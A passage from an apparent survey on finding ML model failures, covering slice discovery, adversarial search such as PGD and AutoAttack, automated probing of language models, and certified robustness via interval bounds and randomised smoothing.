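Precision at 10 depends only on a slice's top ten cases. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures **slice homogeneity**, the share of all cases in a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice it matches. The method audits a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts, such as "asymmetry" in a picture of a mole, and then bases its answer only on those predictions. CB-SLICE changes each concept prediction in turn to find which most affect the model's answers on misclassified cases.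 It then groups those cases by the model's confidence in the most influential concepts and describes each group by the concepts that most strongly determine which cases belong to it.

The table compares it with Domino and *HiBug2* (2025), which searches combinations of descriptive tags. Each cell gives precision at 10, then homogeneity, averaged over five runs. All three methods were used to audit concept bottleneck models.

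| Dataset | Planted or known failures | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | birds on mismatched backgrounds | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces, classified by sex) | blond men; women with heavy make-up | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | cats outdoors; dogs indoors | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
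| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 1 + 1 not in red; 2 + 2 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

On MetaShift, Domino's top ten cases were nearly as good as CB-SLICE's, but most of the other cases in Domino's slice did not belong there. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that part of CB-SLICE's advantage comes from grouping only misclassified cases, since Domino's slices can also contain correctly classified ones. CB-SLICE also needs labels for every concept, and in these tests the labelled concepts included the properties behind the failures, such as the background of each bird and the red colour of the digits. An auditor facing an unknown failure might not have such labels.

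It also found problems that nobody had planted. The model for adding digits often misclassified a 3 on the right as a 2. On Waterbirds, the model misclassified some landbirds because it had wrongly predicted that they were medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain the errors.

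Scores from different planted-failure experiments are hard to compare. Konforti's team measured a precision at 10 of 0.53 for Domino on Waterbirds with an ordinary network, but *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a published figure of 1.00. One likely reason is that Konforti's team drew their validation images from the training data, where birds on the wrong background are rare, so Domino had fewer of them to find.

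### Failures of individual objects

A model may miss one of 20 cars in a photograph of a street. Methods that score whole images cannot easily show what is special about that car. GH-ESD is designed for such problems in object detection (drawing a box around each object) and segmentation (marking each object's exact outline).

GH-ESD starts with possible explanations instead of clusters. A language model proposes reasons why the task might be hard, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and others come from descriptions of the images. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each explanation fits each object, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps an explanation if errors become more common as its score rises. This test is fairly lenient because it covers many score ranges and uses the one where errors rise most steeply. A stricter version based on rank correlation performed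 about equally well.

To test GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues ran four object detectors and one segmentation model on about 12,000 images. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 42 failing slices, 21 for each task, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices. GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73 for detection, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. For segmentation it was 0.805, although GH-ESD completely missed one slice, surfboards on land.

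The difference in usability may matter more. GH-ESD returned 102 slices for detection, and a language model judged 74% of them to match one of the known failures. HiBug2 returned 3,666, of which 36% matched. Relationships are also hard to express with tags. For example, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" do not specify whether the bicycle or the person is in front.

These failures came from real models, which makes the test more realistic than most. But Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, so the methods did not have to distinguish these failures from the many other errors a real model makes.

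They also used one discovered slice, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to retrain a detector with group DRO. Average precision (a standard detection score out of 100) on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining raised it to 28.6. Some of the group DRO gain may come from that run's learning rate, which was five times as high.

### Adding medical reports

In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use radiologists' reports and technical metadata as well as X-rays. They planted three failures. A classifier for collapsed lungs learned to treat medical devices as a clue. A classifier for enlarged hearts was trained on very few positive cases X-rayed from the side. A third classifier, for any abnormal finding, was trained on frontal X-rays on which 30% of the positive labels were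 wrong. For each failure, they trained classifiers on 100 random samples of 1,000 X-rays and searched for the failure in test sets of 300, of which 20% belonged to the planted slice.

The table gives mean precision at 10. The last row shows how often the planted property appeared among all the classifier's errors, without any slicing.

| Information used | Misleading clue | Rare view | Wrong labels |
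|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| X-ray and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| X-ray, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| No slicing | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Using all the information never worked best. Metadata alone worked best for the rare view because the metadata record the view, so a search of recorded attributes might have done just as well. Wrong labels were the hardest case. Only three of the seven combinations that Liu and colleagues tried beat the no-slicing baseline, even though each score came from whichever of up to five slices matched best, which an auditor could not have identified without knowing the answer. Every combination improved when the planted slice made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%, but real failing slices are often much rarer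 than 20%.

Their program also listed the words most typical of each failing slice. For the wrongly labelled frontal X-rays, one of these words was "portable". Portable machines usually take frontal X-rays, so the word was a useful clue, but someone without medical knowledge could easily have blamed the machines.

### Can people describe the failure correctly?

In most slice discovery methods, the final step is for a person to work out what the examples in a slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this. They recruited 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning and gave each student 12 slices of photographs from a model that recognises everyday objects. Some slices came from Domino, others came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random selections of the model's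 errors, but the students did not know which were which. For each slice, the students described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description and checked the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points below the model's accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

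| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions that could be checked were wrong. A developer who acted on a wrong description might spend months collecting unnecessary data.

Slices that looked coherent were no more likely to produce correct descriptions. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors. Even if a model recognises giraffes equally well in snow and elsewhere, a method can put the few snowy giraffes the model missed into one slice and leave out the many it recognised. The slice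 then looks like clear evidence of a problem with snow.

The students also disagreed. Three of them saw each slice, and for 75% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, at least one gave a different explanation from the others. People who know a field well might do better than students looking at everyday photographs, but the study did not test this.

A simple remedy is to treat the description as a hypothesis and test it on every example that fits, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that collects all the examples matching a description. This test would expose the problem with the snowy giraffes, and it is more convincing on data that the search never used.

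A later user study of HiBug2 provides little evidence about correctness. All four participants, who worked in machine learning, preferred HiBug2 to its predecessor on every criterion, including how coherent and insightful its slices were. But Johnson's results suggest that people's impressions of coherence are a poor guide to whether a slice reveals a real failure.

### What can go wrong with a search

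Wrong labels in test data can make a model appear to fail. Chung's team tested Slice Finder partly on artificial data that their model classified perfectly. They simulated failures by flipping each label in certain slices with a probability of 50%. Slice Finder was good at recovering these slices, but it could not distinguish the wrong labels from model errors. Real data can also be mislabeled. In the collection of bone X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, the labels marked only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative joint disease as abnormal, so a model that correctly called the rest abnormal would get a worse score. Before anyone retrains a model to fix a slice, a specialist should check a sample of the slice's labels.

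The errors in a slice may also have no common cause. Clustering methods group the data regardless, and a person who expects a pattern will often find one. To address this, CB-SLICE ranks slices higher when they are large, their members look alike and the model makes the same mistake on them. GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" as an explanation because errors did not consistently increase with how well the description fitted. Its test of cars hidden by trees was inconclusive because there were too few of them. These filters save people's time, but the user study found that a coherent cluster can still be misleading.

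Finally, these methods can only find failures that occur in the test data. If the hospitals' 10,000 X-rays had included none from portable machines, searching the results could not have revealed that the model fails on them. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about failures that are present but rare. Eyuboglu's team worry that tools like theirs could give developers "a false sense of security", and they advise also running standard tests on representative data. To find failures outside the test data, testers have to collect or generate new inputs.

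## Experiments that search for new failing inputs

A tester can search for failures outside the test data by generating new inputs and keeping the ones the model gets wrong. Random generation is slow when failures are rare, so most methods use the model's response to one input to choose the next one.

### Gradient search

The standard method for image classifiers is **projected gradient descent**, or PGD. It starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and searches for a small change that makes the model misclassify it. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, to change by up to 8, and they write this perturbation budget as ε = 8/255.

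The program first calculates the model's loss on the image. It then calculates the gradient, which shows for every colour value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. It moves each value one step in the direction that raises the loss, and if a step takes a value outside the budget, it moves that value back to the nearest allowed one. It then repeats the process from the altered image, often 20 to 100 times:

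x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η × sign(∇loss(x⁽ᵏ⁾)))

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, ∇loss is the gradient of the loss, η is the step size, and P brings the image back within the budget. For example, a colour value that starts at 100 can range from 92 to 108. If the step size is 3 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 103, then 106, then 109, which P reduces to 108.

If the search changes the model's answer, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on the altered image. A search that finds no failure may have missed a damaging change, either because the step size was wrong or because the search stopped at a local maximum of the loss when the loss was higher elsewhere in the budget.

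Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe how a model can look robust because its scores are large. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" become probabilities of 73% and 27%. If a developer multiplies every score by 1,000, the model still answers "cat", but the computer rounds the probabilities to 100% and 0%. The gradient of the usual loss is then zero, so PGD has no direction to move in, and the model looks robust even though its answers haven't changed. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one published model by a constant, PGD began to work on it.

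They also designed a loss that multiplying the scores does not affect:

loss = −(score of correct class − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class correct, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. The paper's version of PGD halves the step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. AutoAttack, the paper's standard test, runs this search with both losses and adds two different attacks, one of which uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. In tests on more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but two models. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

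Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark for robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest result from any known attack. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026.

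| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Top entry with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (2020) | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
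| Jacobian regularisation (2020) | 93.79% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| Normal training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse would rank first under AutoAttack alone, but a stronger attack put it second. Every figure in the last column is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy. A better attack could lower any figure above zero, and only a proof can establish a lower limit.

The 2024 model was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained models of the same design and finds that the robust ones are 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unaltered images. The robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench*, tested with half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10, range from 26% to 64% in robust accuracy.

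### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller adapted a method from privacy research to find the images on which a defence is weakest. In the original method, auditors plant special examples, called canaries, in a model's training data.

They first train a reference model on the unaltered data. For each training image, they find the runner-up, which is the wrong class with the highest score. The margin m(x) is the correct class's score minus the runner-up's score. They then estimate how small the margin could become within the perturbation budget:

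estimated smallest margin = m(x) − ε × ‖∇m(x)‖₁

‖∇m(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the margin's gradient. Multiplying it by ε gives the largest possible drop in the margin if the margin changed linearly with the colour values. The images with the lowest estimates become canaries. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, they made up 1% of the training data, or 500 images.

Jung and Szyller replace each canary's label with the runner-up class, leave the picture unchanged and train a new model with the defence they want to audit. They then check which canaries the model has learned to give the false label. With standard adversarial training, the model learned 337 of the 500 canaries (67.40%). A 20-step PGD search for a change to the picture that restores the original label succeeded on 307 of these (91.10%). An ordinary attack on the same model, with the same budget, succeeded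 on only 36.82% of the test images that the model had classified correctly.

The audit measures severity and coverage separately. For severity, Jung and Szyller repeat the search with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and record the smallest one that restores each canary's label. Under standard adversarial training, this smallest budget averaged 3.87/255, and a budget of 4/255 was enough to restore the labels of 61.13% of the learned canaries. Coverage is the share of learned canaries whose labels the search restores within the full budget. An audit could find a few failures that need only tiny changes or many that need larger ones, and a combined score would not distinguish these cases.

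The table compares standard adversarial training with two variants, MART and TRADES.

| | Standard | MART | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 51.31% | 52.72% | 49.79% |
| Success rate of usual attack | 36.82% | 35.49% | 38.65% |
| Canaries learned | 67.40% | 80.60% | 98.00% |
| Learned canaries restored | 91.10% | 88.59% | 64.29% |
| Average smallest change | 3.87/255 | 4.41/255 | 5.28/255 |

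The three methods have similar robust accuracy, but the share of learned canaries restored ranges from 64% to 91%. This share excludes canaries that the model never learned, and it makes TRADES look much stronger than standard adversarial training. As a share of all 500 canaries, the search restored about 61% under standard training, 63% under TRADES and 71% under MART, which changes the order of the three methods. The average smallest change also includes only successful searches, so it needs to be read together with coverage.

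The share of learned canaries restored varied little across Jung and Szyller's three runs of standard adversarial training, from 88.45% to 91.10%. They also strengthened the audit by moving each canary closer to the boundary between its two labels and retraining. After two rounds, the share for TRADES rose to 73.81% and the average smallest change fell to 4.27/255.

### What canaries reveal about ordinary images

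The difference between 91.10% and 36.82% arises partly because the canary search turns a wrong answer back into the right one, while a usual attack does the reverse. A mislabelled canary still looks like a cat, and the model has learned from thousands of correctly labelled cats, so it isn't surprising that a small change often restores the answer "cat".

Jung and Szyller's method of selecting canaries seems to explain less of the difference. When they chose the images and false labels at random, the model learned only 15 of the 500 canaries, but the search still restored 12 of those 15. These numbers are small, but they suggest that most learned false labels are easy to reverse, even on images that the reference model did not identify as weak.

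To test whether ordinary images behave the same way, Jung and Szyller matched each canary with another training image of the same class and a similar estimated margin, leaving its label unchanged. The trained model gave 119 of these 500 images the runner-up label, and the search restored the correct label for 118 of them (99.16%). The average change needed was 2.82/255, smaller than for the canaries. This kind of error is therefore easy to reverse even without mislabelling, though mislabelling makes it more common.

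A further experiment supports this. The search restored about 66% of the images that the model gave the runner-up label, whether Jung and Szyller had inserted them once with a false label or not at all. After ten insertions, the share fell to 36% because the model's prediction of the false label was harder to change.

These results are evidence that some ordinary images lie very close to a boundary between classes. If a tiny change to a misclassified image corrects the model's answer, then the altered image is classified correctly but is very close to an error. But the results don't show how easily an attacker could cause errors on the ordinary images that the model gets right. To test this directly, researchers could run the usual attack on the correctly classified images among the 500 matched ones and compare the success rate with that for randomly chosen training images.

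The canary audit evaluates a training method more than a particular model, because the developer has to train a new model that contains the canaries. Under standard adversarial training, the model with canaries was about three points less accurate on unaltered images than the one without. A hospital that has bought a finished model could not run this audit on it.

### Searching over conditions that people can describe

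PGD makes tiny changes to one image, and a developer can rarely tell from them what to fix. Other searches vary conditions such as viewpoint or lighting. If the failures cluster under particular conditions, the developer can describe them in plain terms, such as "cans seen from above".

An early example is the Adversarial Examiner, from Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*. They used three-dimensional models of objects in 55 classes and graphics software that turns an object and a set of conditions into a picture. The search controlled nine conditions, including the position of the camera and the strength and position of a lamp. It chose a setting, produced the picture, recorded how much probability the classifier gave to the correct class, and used the result to choose the next setting. The final score has the same form as robust accuracy,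 with conditions in place of pixel changes:

score = mean over objects of the worst result over conditions

Pixel attacks start from a particular image and stay near it. The Examiner has no natural starting point, so it searches the whole range of conditions.

Shu and colleagues tried two search methods. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the result depends on the conditions and tests the settings that look most promising. Reinforcement learning trains a small network to propose settings and rewards it when the classifier does badly. The table shows the average probability that a ResNet34 classifier assigned to the correct class.

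| Search method | At the start | After 100 steps | After 300 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 64.19% | 54.89% | 48.07% | 45.55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.03% | 68.58% | 38.86% | 13.13% |

After 100 steps, reinforcement learning had found almost nothing, and a tester who stopped there would have thought the classifier much more reliable than it was. The 500-step results may also overstate its reliability, since neither search is guaranteed to have found the worst conditions.

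To check whether the search could find a known weakness, Shu and colleagues trained a classifier only on pictures taken from within 30 degrees of the horizontal, then let the search use any viewpoint. For cans, the failures it found formed two large clusters, views from the top and views from the bottom, which matched the two weaknesses they had planted. This is encouraging, but they plotted the result for one kind of object and did not measure how often the search would succeed.

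It also matters whether a person could recognise the object. Shu and colleagues assume that no allowed condition changes the correct answer, but they report that barrels and bowls look very similar from below. An error on such a picture may be due more to the picture's ambiguity than to a fault in the classifier.

In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) used reinforcement learning to search for changes to real photographs that make a classifier fail. Their program could rotate a photograph, darken it or change its colour saturation, in 125 combinations, and received a higher reward when the classifier was confidently wrong. It found 499 failures of the classifier AlexNet, while random search found 33. For the more accurate EfficientNetV2, it found 109 and random search found 13.

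These counts overstate the program's advantage if the goal is to find different kinds of failure. The program kept returning to combinations that had already produced failures, so the failures it found were concentrated in fewer combinations than those from random search. With only 125 combinations, a tester could also try each one on a sample of photographs and compare error rates. A learned search has a clearer advantage when there are too many combinations to try, and Sagar and colleagues also ran theirs with 15,625. When they retrained the classifiers on the failures, the program found fewer failures, but the most common ones came from different combinations, so a developer would have to search again after each repair.

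### Automated probing of language models

A program can search for a language model's failures by varying the topic and details of questions. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write questions for another. It restricts the search to questions with a definite right answer, such as factual questions, calculations and short programming tasks.

The search starts with questions from an existing benchmark that the tested model got wrong and adds new questions in two ways. In a broad search, the question writer sees a representative sample of earlier questions and has to choose a different topic. In a local search, it changes a detail in one earlier question, such as a name or a quantity. The writer can search the web and run Python code to establish the correct answer, and a judge model then compares the tested model's answer with the correct one.

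To decide which earlier question to follow up, ProbeLLM gives each candidate a score:

score = share of its follow-ups that the tested model failed + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of follow-ups the question has had, N is the total number of follow-ups in the branch of the search that contains it, and β sets how strongly to favour questions with few follow-ups. If N is 20 and β is 1, a question with 6 failures in 10 follow-ups scores about 1.15, while one with 1 failure in 2 scores about 1.72 and gets the next follow-up. A similar rule determines whether to search broadly or locally.

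ProbeLLM then groups the failures. A language model describes each error, and the program clusters the failures using both the description and the question, so that the groups reflect how the tested model went wrong as well as the topic. Another language model names each cluster after seeing its most typical failures, some at its edge, and the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. Including correct answers partly addresses the problem in the snowy giraffe example, where people saw only errors and blamed the snow.

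Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 questions for each of five benchmarks. Average error rates ranged from 37% for GPT-oss-20b to 80% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a comparison of OpenAI's models, the error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, to 29% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. One of GPT-5.2's groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. Each question cost less than ten cents to produce and check.

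The error rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search is designed to oversample questions that the models get wrong. The rates also depend on which model writes the questions. The table gives average error rates over the four benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used with all three question-writing models.

| Tested model | Questions by GPT-5.2 | Questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions by Llama 3.3 70B |
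|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 31% | 56% |

Gemini does clearly better than DeepSeek on questions written by Claude, slightly worse on those written by GPT-5.2, and equally well on those written by Llama. A developer comparing two models should therefore give both the same questions, or at least repeat the search with several question writers.

Some of the failures are probably due to wrong reference answers. Five people with a background in computer science checked a sample and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If the remaining 6.4% are wrong and the tested model answers those questions correctly, the judge will count its correct answers as failures. For a model with a measured error rate of 40%, that would be up to 16% of its failures. The judge agreed with the human checkers in every case.

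Between 31.7% and 50.5% of the failures did not fit into any group, depending on the model tested. On Llama 3.1 8B the share was 37.0%, compared with 60.9% for AutoDetect, an earlier method. The checkers found the groups coherent. When shown four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They rated the group descriptions at more than 4 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness.

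But as with slices of photographs, a coherent group can still be given a wrong description, so a developer should test each description on new questions that fit it. ProbeLLM's local search does something similar by varying questions the model has failed, but it runs before anyone has written a description.

### When unrealistic inputs matter

A common objection to all these searches is that the failing inputs they find may never occur in use. Camera noise does not follow a classifier's gradient, and few people photograph cans from below. Whether the objection matters depends on what could produce such inputs.

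An attacker could plausibly produce a failing input if they have a reason to cause the error and can make the same change as the tester. A person who uploads a picture to get past a filter for banned images can alter every pixel, so pixel attacks are realistic in that case. They are much less realistic for the fracture model if X-rays go straight from the hospital's machines to the software, but would be realistic if an insurer used the same model to check X-rays that claimants sent in. Keeping the model secret gives limited protection, since one of the attacks in AutoAttack needs only the model's outputs.

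Even when a model faces a real attacker, the test may allow the wrong changes to the input. Someone who wants to fool an age check has no reason to keep each pixel change within 8/255 if visibly changing their appearance works. High robust accuracy against small pixel changes would then provide little reassurance.

A changing environment can also answer the objection, but mostly for conditions that people can describe. Sagar and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose object detector fails equally often in rain and in snow. While the car operates only in a tropical city, its developers can ignore the snow and work on the rain. If the company later expands to a colder city, the snow failures become important, and developers who have a record of them will know to fix them first. But a change of environment is unlikely to produce the precise pattern that a gradient search finds. In the PRBench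 results, for example, a normally trained model withstood most small random changes but failed on every image under attack.

Rare inputs can still be realistic. Shu and colleagues describe a test for a self-driving car that has a million pictures of normal roads and one of a baby in front of the car. A model that always keeps driving would get almost every picture right but fail on the one with the baby, which could happen on a real road. The importance of such a failure depends on how harmful it is and how often it will happen, which testers have to estimate separately.

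Sometimes the objection holds. Suppose a factory uses a model to sort cans under a fixed overhead camera and constant lighting, and nobody outside can send the model pictures. A failure on cans seen from below then gives the factory no reason to reject the model. Training the model to resist pixel attacks could even make it worse at its job, given the loss of accuracy that *VanillaBench* reports.

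A strange failure sometimes reveals a flaw that also affects ordinary inputs, and a tester can check whether it does. If the classifier fails on cans seen from below because it relies too much on the label, it should also do worse on ordinary pictures of cans with torn or missing labels. If it does just as well on those, the objection stands.

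## Proofs that cover every input in a region

If a search finds an altered X-ray that the fracture model gets wrong, the worst case is at least that bad. A **certificate** is a proof that a model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region, so the worst case in that region is no worse than those limits. A search that finds no errors doesn't prove this, because it can miss them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a small network that reads a handwritten eight correctly. A gradient search with ten restarts did not change the answer, but an exhaustive search found an allowed alteration that the network read as a two.

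A verification tool may prove the property, find an input that violates it, or run out of time without doing either. If it runs out of time, the worst case is known only to lie between the worst failure anyone has found and the best limit anyone has proved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for two networks trained to be easy to verify. A tool had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 2/255.

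| | Narrower network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered images | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Proved correct under every allowed change | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Undecided | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Possible range of robust accuracy | 66.04% to 72.62% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The narrower network has the better guarantee, but the wider one may be more robust, because the two ranges overlap.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

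The simplest way to get a certificate is **interval bound propagation**, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network from the inputs to the output. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂

The network outputs "fracture" if the score is above zero. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, the hidden values are 1.5 and 0.5 and the score is 1. Suppose x₁ and x₂ may each change by up to 0.4.

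| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1.3 |
| score | −0.6 | 2.3 |

The lower limit of a difference is the first lower limit minus the second upper limit, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.6 − 0.9. For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r:

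new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W|r

where |W| contains the weights without their signs. The calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The computed lower limit on the score is below zero, so interval bound propagation gives no certificate. The limit is too low because the method does not account for the two neurons' shared inputs. It combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.6, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.4, and x₁ cannot be both. The score actually equals 2x₂ when x₁ is at least x₂ and x₁ + x₂ otherwise, so it never falls below 0.2, and the answer is "fracture" throughout the region. The method can certify this input only for budgets below 0.25, although the answer stays the same for any budget below 0.5. In a deep network, the excess width of each layer's intervals carries into the next layer and usually grows.

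One remedy is to train the network so that the limits stay tight. Gowal and colleagues added a penalty based on the limits to the training loss and reached a proved robust accuracy of 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. Almost eight years later, the best of the competition's networks at that budget reaches 35.49% and correctly classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images. RobustBench's top model is far more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images but has no proof, so developers still give up a lot of accuracy to get one.

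### Tighter limits

Another remedy is to remember how the neurons depend on the inputs. In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 1.3, and over that range h₂ never rises above a straight line:

h₂ ≤ 0.8125 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3)

Substituting this into the score gives

score ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.05, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1. This is above zero, so the answer is certified. Zonotopes, covered in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), also keep relations between neurons by describing their values with shared terms. Tools sometimes discard some of those terms to save time.

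A tool can also split the region and certify each part. If it cuts the range of x₁ into eight equal pieces, plain interval bound propagation gives a lower limit of 0.1 or more on each. Many tools split on neurons instead, treating "h₂ is zero" and "h₂ is positive" as separate cases. With n undecided neurons there may be 2ⁿ cases, which is why tools run out of time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which always determine whether a model is robust if given enough time, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify a robust model.

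### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues improved the guarantee for **randomised smoothing**, an existing method that does not look inside the network at all. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, no change shorter than R can alter the result of the vote:

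R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from *Accuracy on the Line*. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of noisy copies give one answer while 10% give another. The values of Φ⁻¹ for these two proportions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. An attacker limited to a total change of that size could change one colour value by 163 out of 255, or a thousand values by about 5 each.

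The proof relies on overlap: a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud lies where the old one was. Cohen and colleagues show that the winning answer loses the most votes when the original classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. Even in that case, the winner in the example keeps 61% of the votes after a change of length 0.5 and falls to 50% only at 0.64.

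The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network. An auditor has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, and an unlucky sample gives a radius that is too large. If the model gives the same answer on all 1,000 copies, the auditor can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 99.3%, which makes R about 1.23. The same result on 100,000 copies raises R to about 1.91. An auditor who certifies 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence each should expect up to about ten faulty certificates. If the estimate of p₁ is sound, the certificate covers every change within the radius, whereas the probabilistic robustness of Robey and colleagues allows some changes to alter the answer.

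Smoothing works with a network of any size or design. In 2019 it produced a classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that was certifiably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of images, when no other certified method could handle the task. But the certificate applies to the vote, not the original classifier, so a hospital would have to run its model many times on each X-ray. The radius also describes a different region from the usual perturbation budget. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74, well outside the radius of 0.64 in the example.

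### Comparing a model with a trusted one

Certificates of robustness mostly cover small neighbourhoods of particular inputs. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, consider much larger regions and ask how far a model f ever departs from a reference model f₀ that people already trust:

**maximum deviation** = maximum over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D measures the difference between two outputs. C is meant to contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

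Some types of model allow an exact answer:

| Type of model | Result |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | exact |
| Linear and additive models | exact, if the reference is a tree or a suitable additive model |
| Tree ensembles, such as random forests | upper and lower limits that narrow as the search runs |
| Neural networks | no tailored method, only general search |

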